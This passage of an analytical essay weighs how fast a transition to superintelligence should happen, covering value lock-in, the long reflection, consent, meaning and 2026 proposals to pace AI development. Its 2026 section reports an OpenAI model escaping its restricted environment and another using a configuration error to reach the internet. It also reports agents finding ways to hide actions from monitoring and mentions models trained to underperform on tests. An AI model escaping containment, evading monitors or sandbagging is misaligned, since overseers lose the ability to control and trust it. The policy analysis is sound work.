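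Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. So as long as nobody knows who will win, individuals have the same reason as countries to agree on limits in advance. That reason is weaker for anyone who already expects to win.

### How a regime could become permanent

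Regimes have often changed because a ruler died. After Franco's death in 1975, Spain held free elections within two years. Regimes have also changed because officials lost faith, soldiers switched sides or the next generation wanted something else. Advanced technology might block each of these routes, resulting in lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse.

Loyal AI systems matter most to how long a ruler could keep power. A ruler can never be sure that human supporters will stay loyal, but could save a copy of a loyal AI system and keep replacing the workforce with copies of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to scriptures and constitutions, which help institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the text unchanged. With AI, people might be able to copy the whole regime. Better surveillance and lie detection could also expose dissenters, and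 medicine might keep the ruler alive.

Values could become permanent even if no tyrant imposed them. Two countries might sign a treaty and have machines enforce it forever, even if both later regretted it. Religious believers might alter their own minds, or their children's, so that they could never lose their faith.

A short transition makes lock-in more likely to favour whoever happens to be in charge when these tools arrive. A country with four-year terms holds 25 elections in a century but only two or three in a decade. If the transition took hours, it would hold none, and the people in office that day would make all the decisions.

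How long lock-in could last is much less certain. For a regime to have an even chance of surviving a thousand years, its risk of collapse would have to stay below about 0.07% a year. For a million years, the risk would have to be a thousand times lower. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he names this as one of the weakest parts of his case. He calls his main discussion of the claim "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it.

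Even a regime that lasted two centuries rather than billions of years would be worrying, because it would outlive everyone who remembered anything else. And its ruler wouldn't have to be invulnerable to stay in power if the machines also made opposition very hard to start.

### Time for moral change

If someone had made the dominant values of 1700 permanent, acceptance of slavery would very probably have been among them. A few settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had signed one of the first written protests against slavery in the American colonies in 1688. But Britain did not ban the slave trade until 1807, and Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888, two hundred years after the Germantown protest.

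People today may be making mistakes that their descendants would find as shocking as slavery. If technology sped up tenfold but moral argument did not, a century's worth of new technology would arrive in ten years, one twentieth of the time abolition took. AI could help spread good arguments, and perhaps find them. But abolition also required revolts by enslaved people, long political campaigns and, in the United States, a civil war, so time helped only because people were still able to resist.

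Time doesn't reliably improve values either. The Atlantic slave trade grew for most of the century after the Germantown protest. The last hundred years brought universal human rights, feminism and decolonisation, but also fascism and Maoism. Hindsight is also a problem, since people in any period tend to judge their ancestors by the values that won. The example of slavery does support keeping the ability to correct mistakes. A permanent choice made in 1700 would have been a disaster for the enslaved because it would have ruled out even slow correction.

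### The long reflection

Some philosophers go further and propose that once humanity has made itself reasonably safe from extinction, it should put off irreversible projects, such as settling other stars, until it has worked out what is worth doing. They call this period the long reflection. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as suggesting it last "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill as suggesting perhaps a million years.

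On the impersonal view, even a million years of reflection could be worthwhile. Bostrom's earlier estimate assumes that the future lasts a billion years, so the delay would lose about 0.1% of its value, and the reflection would only have to improve the expected outcome by slightly more than that. For people now alive, the effect depends largely on what is postponed. According to *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, supporters want to postpone substantial settlement of space and the use of technology to enhance human beings. If enhancement included reversing ageing, everyone now alive would die before the reflection was over. If it didn't, medicine could advance as fast as possible while the permanent choices waited.

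Supporters don't claim to know how the reflection should end. According to the same response, humanity might decide never to leave the Earth or change its nature, and this need not count as a failure.

Hanson doubts that anyone could prevent practically irreversible change for centuries in a world like ours. He also expects people to get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and Hanson warns that the reflection might then go on forever, which would be the kind of lock-in it was meant to avoid.

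*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the related worry that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. This seems plausible to the extent that people learn by trying things out. Opponents of slavery, for example, could point to places that had already abolished it. Philosophers in a static world would have fewer such experiments to learn from.

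The long reflection also raises the question of who would be entitled to organise it. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber about MacAskill's book, objects that he and his movement claim the authority to legislate for humanity without its consent, and that most of his examples of long-lasting lock-in came about through conquest. The comparison with conquerors is partly unfair, because the long reflection is meant to prevent lock-in. But somebody would have to stop every group that wanted to go ahead, and a body strong enough to do that might be able to impose its own values.

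A narrower version avoids much of this. Even Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas, for a limited time, to consider especially important decisions. Countries could, for instance, agree not to claim other stars for fifty years, and the agreement would lapse unless they renewed it. They could also refuse to let machines enforce any treaty permanently.

### The dangers of taking longer

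Slow technological progress has political dangers too. Suppose that each year one more group gains a weapon able to cause a global catastrophe, and that each group with such a weapon has a 0.5% chance of using it each year. If defences make these weapons harmless after ten years, the total risk is about 24%. If the defences take thirty years, the risk is about 90%, because there are more groups as well as more years. If the weapons and defences both arrived ten times as fast, so that thirty groups acquired the weapon over three years, the risk would be about 21%. This assumes that defences speed up as much as weapons, which is doubtful for engineered diseases.

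A long arms race also gives rivals more chances to start a war by accident. The Cold War lasted about four decades, and luck may have prevented a nuclear exchange several times. If two countries were certain to race until one of them won or both were safe, a shorter race would mean fewer crises, though each might be harder to manage.

Bostrom and colleagues consider what might happen if someone invented a "doomsday device" that was cheap and easy to build. Preventing its use might require very intrusive surveillance or a "singleton", their term for a single authority able to overrule everyone else. They suggest that if nothing else can prevent catastrophe, it might be better to follow a path that gives some actor a large enough lead to stabilise the world, even though rivals fear such a lead.

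Such an authority might end war between great powers and stop races in which each side neglects safety. But if it could find every hidden weapon, it could probably also find every opponent, and no outside power would be left to challenge it. A bad one could do more harm than the wars it prevented, because nobody could correct it.

Countries might agree to form a world authority, or one country might overpower the rest and impose one. Agreement takes years of negotiation, so a fast transition makes an imposed authority more likely. With a decade or more, countries would have some chance of writing a constitution with courts, limits on surveillance and a way to remove the people in charge. They would need to write it carefully, since machines might enforce it for a very long time.

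### Whether capabilities would spread

A single authority may be unnecessary if no one can stay far ahead. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power. They cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly released AI models trail the best private ones by about four months. That gap is small now, but if progress ran ten times as fast, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Copying would have to speed up about as much as research to preserve today's balance. Companies would also have a stronger motive to keep their best systems secret.

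Spreading AI capabilities protects people from domination but also puts dangerous tools in more hands. Which effect is larger depends on whether the technology makes defence or attack easier. If every country could reliably secure its computers and block attacks, the spread of AI would make them all safer and a rival's lead less frightening. If any small group could build an unstoppable weapon, wide access would be intolerable, and people might accept a strong central authority despite its dangers.

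The political case for speed is strongest when terrible weapons are spreading, defences would soon follow, and whoever gained control of the weapons would still answer to other people. Going slowly makes most sense politically when one government or company could turn a short lead into permanent rule, and the others would use the extra time to build checks on it. If the others would only arm themselves, a slower transition would offer much less protection.

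At ten times the usual pace of progress, either side could be right, since a lead of a few months would be dangerous but rivals could still copy the leader, bargain or form alliances. If the world changed within hours, nobody would have time to do any of this once the change began. A head start of one day could then decide who ruled and which values lasted, unless countries had already agreed on how to share power.

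## What people would lose or keep: understanding, purpose and consent

Suppose none of the disasters considered so far happens. The machines do what people want, nobody uses them to seize power, and everyone shares the medicine and the wealth. People might still be worse off for getting there quickly. They could end up in a world they don't understand, with nothing useful to do, after a change nobody asked them about.

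### A world people can follow

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out things living people want besides long and healthy lives, such as a world they understand. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing their minds. He also doubted that people have much understanding to lose, because most already rely on devices and institutions they don't understand, and even the best educated lack a theory of quantum gravity.

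In a 1998 email discussion of Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan said he had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or even Microsoft Excel. But the engineers who build a 747 together understand it. A passenger who wants to know how the wing works can find someone who knows, and investigators can question that person after a crash. If machines designed an aircraft in an afternoon, no group of people would understand it at first, and passengers would have to rely on the machines' explanations.

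Even good explanations take time to learn. Suppose it takes 100 hours, or about two hours a week, to follow the important changes of an ordinary year. In the decade case, keeping up would take about 19 hours a week. In the hours case, people would face 10,000 hours of learning at once, or five years of full-time study. They could eventually catch up if technology had come close to its limits and changed little afterwards, whereas at the ordinary pace the learning never ends. But they would understand the changes least when the most important decisions had to be made.

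In the 1998 discussion, Vinge made the stronger claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. If he was right, extra time would no more help people understand it than it would help a goldfish, and slower progress would only postpone the moment when people lose track. Hal Finney, another contributor, thought such comparisons were too pessimistic. A butterfly knows nothing about people, but it avoids large animals, which protects it fairly well from people with nets. Humans might likewise predict the few things about superintelligent machines that matter for human safety, though that is much less than most people mean by understanding the world they live in.

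Enhancing people's minds might solve the problem. Michael Lorrey suggested on the same list that the limit of what people can understand is like a horizon, which moves back as they advance. Vinge answered that the comparison works only if the traveller remains the same person, which becomes doubtful when change is large or fast enough. He compared such change to an embryo growing into a child, which he thought was too great a change to call mere improvement.

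Enhancement could also divide people. Finney foresaw "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this, since people have always had more ideas than they could put into use. But someone who refuses a new phone can still talk to a friend who buys one. If understanding the world required a better brain, people who kept the one they had would lose touch with those who didn't. If this happened over a decade rather than a century, the gap could open between spouses instead of distant generations.

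### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that everything goes well and asks what people would then do all day. He calls the result "post-instrumentality", a condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as the shallow part of the problem, because people without jobs could still study and keep fit. The deeper problem is that even those efforts would become pointless if tiny robots could condition a person's muscles during sleep and AI could write a new skill directly into the brain.

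In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent, to an insect's hard outer shell, which holds the soft parts together. To replace these necessities, he starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. He adds what he calls "experience texture", or taking pleasure in something worthwhile, like beauty or truth. His third suggestion is "artificial purpose". Golfers choose the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into 18 holes and don't let themselves carry it there. People in utopia could also choose goals and forbid themselves any help from machines.

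Other people could supply purposes that are less artificial. If Ann wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Ann herself to do something for him, no machine can do it in her place. Spencer Greenberg, the interviewer, gave the example of a wedding speech, which might disappoint the couple if an AI had written it, however good it was. Traditions also need people to take part, since robots performing a ritual wouldn't keep it alive. Bostrom also suspects that there are many "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, that people hardly notice while urgent needs take up their attention.

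Purposes that come from other people are the most convincing, because better technology can't fulfil them. But they last only as long as people keep wanting things from one another. Greenberg mentioned a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but who couldn't say the same about all her friends. Bostrom accepts that if artificial companions became better company than people, they would remove one reason people need each other.

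It is also unclear whether such a life would be meaningful. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which nobody could do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but says Bostrom neither defends it against rival theories nor explains how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

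Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, another review, objects that Bostrom pictures people with today's bodies and desires in a completely transformed world, when anyone who lived to see it would change too. Perhaps future people could alter themselves so that they no longer missed being useful. That would end the distress, but someone who values being useful now may not see it as a solution.

These problems arise mostly from where technology leads, so going more slowly doesn't avoid them. Machines do the research even in the ordinary case, so a scientist who hopes to be the first to discover something would be disappointed at any of the three speeds. Slower progress does leave people with more practical work, but only because it leaves more problems unsolved, and giving doctors a sense of purpose is a poor reason to leave patients ill.

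Speed matters more for people whose plans depend on the world staying as it is. Ten years of training as a surgeon would become pointless if the change took hours, but if it took a century, students could see it coming and choose differently. Bostrom thinks people will need a culture that teaches them to live well without work, through the arts, sport, nature and conversation, which takes a long time to develop. Almost a hundred years ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now be four to eight times richer and hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps 25% less, because they have mostly chosen to consume more.

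But people could develop this culture after the transition. If everyone were healthy and well provided for, a slow adjustment would mean some aimless years. That would be a loss, but a small one compared with the deaths that faster medicine might prevent.

A gradual change may also seem less harmful than it is. Bostrom wonders whether the dislike of artificial friends is a prejudice of people who grew up without them. If such friends replaced human ones over a century, the people who minded would die, and their great-grandchildren would have no human friendships to compare them with. People would complain less than if the change took ten years, but that wouldn't show they had lost less.

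### Agreeing to the change

Electricity and the internet spread without a vote, but slowly enough for some households to refuse them and for legislatures to set conditions. A change that took hours would allow neither, so people would have to consent beforehand to something nobody could describe in any detail.

People might not know that very rapid progress was about to happen. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced programming or research abilities for their own use, out of public view. One of the concerns the researchers raised most often was that progress would accelerate in secret. These were the expectations of a small group, but they point to a problem that slower progress wouldn't solve by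 itself, because a company could also work in secret for years, though the secret would be harder to keep.

Häggström proposes that a rapid transition should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This would be much better than asking nobody, but it would still leave many people without a choice. If 60% of eight billion people voted for the transition, it would go ahead against the wishes of up to 3.2 billion others.

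Whether that is acceptable depends on what the majority imposes. Nobody needs a worldwide vote to offer a cure for ageing, because each patient can refuse it, but no individual can refuse to live in a world where machines far outthink people. If the transition took hours, people would get both at once. In a slower transition, many of the changes would arrive separately, and people could accept the medicine while still arguing about the rest.

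The demand for consent also counts against delay. About 62 million people die each year, and hardly any of them have agreed to wait for a treatment that might have saved them. They are less than 1% of the population, so the majority could easily outvote them. Discussing his comparison with surgery, Bostrom wrote on LessWrong that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that his analysis is meant to inform it. But humanity isn't a single patient who can decide, so the comparison doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail.

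Delay arguably only withholds a benefit, while a rapid transition takes away a world that people already have. This distinction is reasonable while superintelligence is distant, but it weakens once a working system exists and somebody decides not to use it, because people dying during the pause could then name the treatment they were missing. The philosopher David Chalmers mentions a partial remedy, in which people who die too early have their brains frozen in the hope that later technology will revive them. Nobody yet knows whether freezing preserves enough of the brain for this, and only people with enough money can try it.

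People's approval after a transition they were never asked about would mean little unless they were still capable of disapproving. They might be grateful afterwards, and parents make large decisions for children on that basis. But Chalmers warns of machines that satisfy people's values by changing those values, and technology that can reshape human nature could also produce gratitude.

### Extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration

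In 2010 Chalmers described four possible outcomes for humans once machines far surpass them. They could die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or integrate with them by becoming superintelligent themselves. He thought integration would be best for people. Living apart would cut them off from progress, and living as inferiors could make their lives seem much less significant. Living as inferiors would be more attractive, though, if the machines cared above all about human happiness.

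Assuming humanity survives the transition safely, people who had no time to choose would begin unchanged and inferior to machines that thought far better and faster than they did. Living apart from those machines would take preparation, because a separate community needs land, rules and some assurance that others will leave it alone. The Amish, who decide as communities which technologies to accept, have had generations to work out their arrangements.

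Integration raises the question of whether a person would survive it. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a man's brain with an equivalent electronic circuit each month for 100 months, until none of the original is left. He is reasonably confident that the man would survive, and he finds it hard to see why doing it over hours instead of years would make a difference in principle, provided the man's consciousness continued throughout. He is much less sure about methods that destroy the brain and recreate it in a computer all at once.

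Philosophers disagree about such cases. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, about 38% thought or were inclined to think that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy from new matter, while 31% thought or were inclined to think that the person would die. Someone offered instant integration would be making a life-or-death decision on a question that experts can't settle. More time might not settle it, but it would let cautious people wait and see what happened to others. Chalmers expects that once people had friends and relatives with partly electronic brains who behaved normally, few would doubt that they were still conscious. But a copy that merely behaved like the original would reassure people just as well.

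People might still have time to choose after a very fast transition. A safe superintelligence that arrived overnight wouldn't have to change anyone's brain or way of life that quickly. It could offer cures immediately and give each person years to decide whether to accept enhancement. The loss of choice would then be much smaller than it first appears in the hours case. But whoever controlled the machines would have to protect that choice, and the people making it would have had no say in who controlled them.

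### If better minds took over

Some people think it would be no loss if better minds eventually replaced humanity, just as it is no loss to parents if their children surpass them. Chalmers distinguishes between how good a future is for a person and the people they care about, and how good it is that such a future exists at all. Replacement would plausibly be bad in the first sense, but he thinks there is a case that it would be good in the second, at least if more intelligent and complex lives are worth more. Bostrom said in the Clearer Thinking interview that people presumably wouldn't insist on humans staying exactly as they are for millions of years.

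A future full of wonderful machines might be better than one full of people, but it wouldn't be better for people if they had to die to make room. The comparison with parents works best when people choose their successors and live out their own lives first, or become the successors themselves. It works badly if machines replace people within days, because people would have no chance to do any of these things.

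Even someone who would welcome better successors has reason to take time over choosing them. By Bostrom's reckoning in *Astronomical Waste*, a century's delay would lose very little of so long a future, whoever inherits it. Much more would be lost if the successors weren't conscious, because nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. Chalmers thinks machines could be conscious, but other philosophers hold that only living things can be, and no instrument can check who is right.

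### What AI researchers say they want

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research. It reached about 18,500 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they need not worry about a rival getting ahead.

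| Preferred rate of AI progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| The same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

The researchers were almost evenly divided, with about 38% wanting faster progress and 35% wanting slower. Three times as many wanted "much faster" progress as "much slower", but most preferred a pace close to that of late 2023.

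Respondents could see both benefits and dangers in AI, whether or not they wanted faster progress. In the survey as a whole, 68% thought a good outcome from human-level AI was more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The answers provide little evidence about the three speeds compared here, because the question covers five years of AI research, not the remaking of the world after machines surpass people, and "much faster" could mean twice as fast or a hundred times. The answers also don't include reasons, so they might reflect hopes for medicine, fear of losing control or a wish for a more interesting career. The low response rate may have skewed the results, although AI Impacts looked for such bias and found none large enough to matter much.

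Wording can also change people's answers. In a related study of how people estimate existential risks from AI, college graduates gave answers that differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Polls of the general public about superintelligence have the same problem. A question that mentions extinction but not the people who would die while waiting for it is likely to get a different answer from one that mentions those deaths but not extinction.

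The public's answers matter more to consent than the researchers' do, since most of the people affected are not AI researchers. A useful poll would describe both dangers and ask separately about faster medicine, smarter machines and changes to people's own minds, because someone might want medicine to advance as fast as possible but not want any changes to their mind.

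## Whether the speed can be chosen

A view about the best speed is useful only if people can act on it. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the Singularity could happen, it would, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that a law forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected competition to favor machines without strict built-in safety rules, because such rules would make a machine less capable.

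Vinge thought people still had some influence over the transition, and that early choices might make it less harmful. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and admitted that people might not know which push was right.

His argument is strongest when a ban binds only some competitors, and weaker if everyone able to build the machines accepts the same limit and can check that the others keep to it. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect an explosion from far away. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a large secret programme.

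Large AI training runs, like atmospheric nuclear tests, are hard to hide because of the data centres they need. Research into better algorithms is easier to hide, as is work on biological weapons, because a small team can do much of it in an ordinary office. But a government has less reason to cheat on an agreement that delays the technology by a year than on one that bans it forever.

### Pauses, letters and accords in 2026

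In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. According to IFP, an American think tank, they wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to set the pace deliberately, and they asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown.

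In August OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI was contributing more and more to building its successors, and that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about powerful ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn so much from existing models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

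Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown.

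Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed them. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

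Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work in the meantime and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

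Governments did less. On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. The United States also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may prevent a misunderstanding but doesn't limit what either country builds. At the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement.

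These pauses are evidence against the most extreme reading of Vinge, that no competitor would ever give up an advantage. But the companies gave up little by pausing. Eleven days is about a tenth of the four months by which openly released models trail the best private ones, and both companies used the time to fix flaws in their own systems. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and restart. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on, and no binding joint limit exists. The events of 2026 therefore don't refute Vinge's claim that competition makes the transition impossible to prevent, but they were only a weak test of it.

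### Why a joint limit is hard to reach

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that antitrust law might forbid AI companies from pausing together, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

Lawfare also quotes Anthropic's requirements for a credible pause. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. None of the pauses in 2026 met these requirements.

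Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. This is a fair worry about any rule that imposes a fixed cost. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies developing the most advanced AI, which protects most small firms. However, Axios notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

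Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* predicts renewed efforts to regulate AI. A new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress.

China is the other main difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to make this objection fairly weak. He wishes Amodei would say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would remove the concern about China. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply.

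### Ways to slow progress

The proposals differ in what they slow and in whose cooperation they need.

| Measure | What it slows | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite ban | All work on advanced AI | Every country able to do the work | Secret research, especially on algorithms |
| Pauses at set capability levels | Training or release beyond each level | Leading companies and their governments | No accepted way to measure the levels |
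| Monthly limit on capability growth or risk | The rate of progress | Leading companies, governments and outside assessors | Risk is hard to estimate, and companies can hide abilities |
| Waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | The feedback loop between AI and AI research | Leading companies and their governments | Many small upgrades might escape the rule |
| Protective technologies first | Nothing, but it speeds up defences | Any one government or company | Defences may still come too late |
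| International convention | Frontier development, for one month | The United States, then other countries | A month is short for writing treaties |

Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest limits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes their plan as a treaty under which countries would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest using the delay to genetically engineer exceptionally intelligent people, who could then help humanity through the transition.

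A ban on hardware alone would soon stop being effective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research on algorithms, which inspectors would find hardest to detect. A ban would prevent the most danger if it held, but it needs the widest agreement and the most intrusive inspections, and people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

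Pauses at set capability levels would stop progress when a model reached an agreed threshold and keep it stopped until safety caught up. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power. He wants an expert agency to set them and proposes no values himself, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of his second essay. In late November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next limit.

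Pachocki suggests basing limits on perplexity, along with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Developers can check perplexity during training, so they could stop a run before it finished. But perplexity misses much of what a model gains from later training or better tools, so two models with the same score might differ greatly in ability. Pachocki hasn't said where the limits should start.

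Such a system would need measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions for assessing models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which examines an earlier OpenAI proposal, finds that policymakers would still have to create most of these. The thresholds would also need a safety margin. If a single training run can raise capability by 20 points on some scale and the danger begins at 100, developers who test only finished models have to stop at 80.

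A regulator could instead limit the rate of progress, for example by letting a company's models gain no more than one point a month on an agreed index. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests, or improve abilities that the index doesn't cover. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends limiting danger rather than progress. Outside assessors would make sure that each company creates less than, say, a 1% existential risk per month. The group accepts that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to do competently.

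A monthly limit on risk also does not cap the total risk. A company that took a 1% risk every month would run a total risk of 11% over a year, 17% over eighteen months and 70% over ten years. The limit would have to become stricter over time or apply only for a short period. Otherwise a slow and apparently cautious programme could be more dangerous than a quick one.

### Making AI wait before it improves AI

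Amodei's most specific proposal is a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, but could use it for safety work during that time. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which Amodei describes as an experiment.

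Such a rule sets a minimum generation time. The table adds a waiting period to the earlier illustration, in which capability doubles with each generation. The first generation takes 90 days, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before it.

| Wait after each generation | Months until capability is 256 times as high | Months until it is about 4 million times as high | Most generations possible in a year |
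|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | No limit |
| 14 days | 13 | 20 | 26 |
| 60 days | 23 | 51 | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 | 72 | 4 |

Even a 14-day wait prevents the final rush, when generations would otherwise take hours. It makes little difference early on, when each generation already takes months. The table also leaves out any work done on the next model during the wait. A company could keep using its older models for that work, so the real delay would be shorter.

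Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically, that once AI takes over its own improvement, it needs six more generations to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months, which is about the extra time that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Häggström's arithmetic is therefore a strong objection to Anthropic's present rule but a weaker one to the law Amodei proposes. He would object to the law too, since he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and thinks the only sensible course is to stop the car.

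A company might also avoid the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of which counts as a much more capable model. Regulators could prevent this by adding up all the improvements since the last wait, but they would need the same measurements of capability that the threshold proposals require.

### Defences and a convention

Governments can also change the order in which technologies arrive. They could pay for vaccine factories, secure software and better tests of AI before dangerous systems exist. One country can do this alone, and its rivals lose nothing if it succeeds, so Vinge's argument hardly applies. But changing the order doesn't change the pace of AI, and some defensive research, such as the search for software flaws, also helps attackers.

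In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a convention that would begin once AI reaches an agreed threshold, defined by technical tests and confirmed by a panel of experts. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to help write treaties. Only countries that also verifiably paused could send delegates. The treaties would cover limits on AI, ownership of new resources in space and on Earth, the protection of democracy, income for people whose work had lost its value, and rights for digital minds.

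The condition gives other countries a reason to pause, because those that refuse would have no say in the new rules. The timing also makes sense, since AI would be strong enough to help the negotiators but perhaps not yet strong enough to give one country a permanent advantage. But a month is very short. Countries took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers only part of what MacAskill has in mind. AI could speed up the drafting, but governments would still have to decide what they were willing to give up. The plan looks more realistic if countries draft most of the treaties beforehand and use the month to settle the remaining disputes.

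### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom, who favours a short pause just before deployment, lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse. For example, developers might carry on in secret or in less cooperative countries. If the pause exempted national security, armies would take over the work, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Countries that had signed an agreement might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating, and the accusations might lead to conflict.

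Inspections are the obvious reply, and an agreement would have to cover military projects too. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare such inspections now. This makes sense because almost any joint limit between the two countries would require them. A company that is ahead can also pause without a treaty until its nearest rival catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it ends by itself and needs no new authority. But he estimates that the current lead is a few months at most, and it is unclear which company has it.

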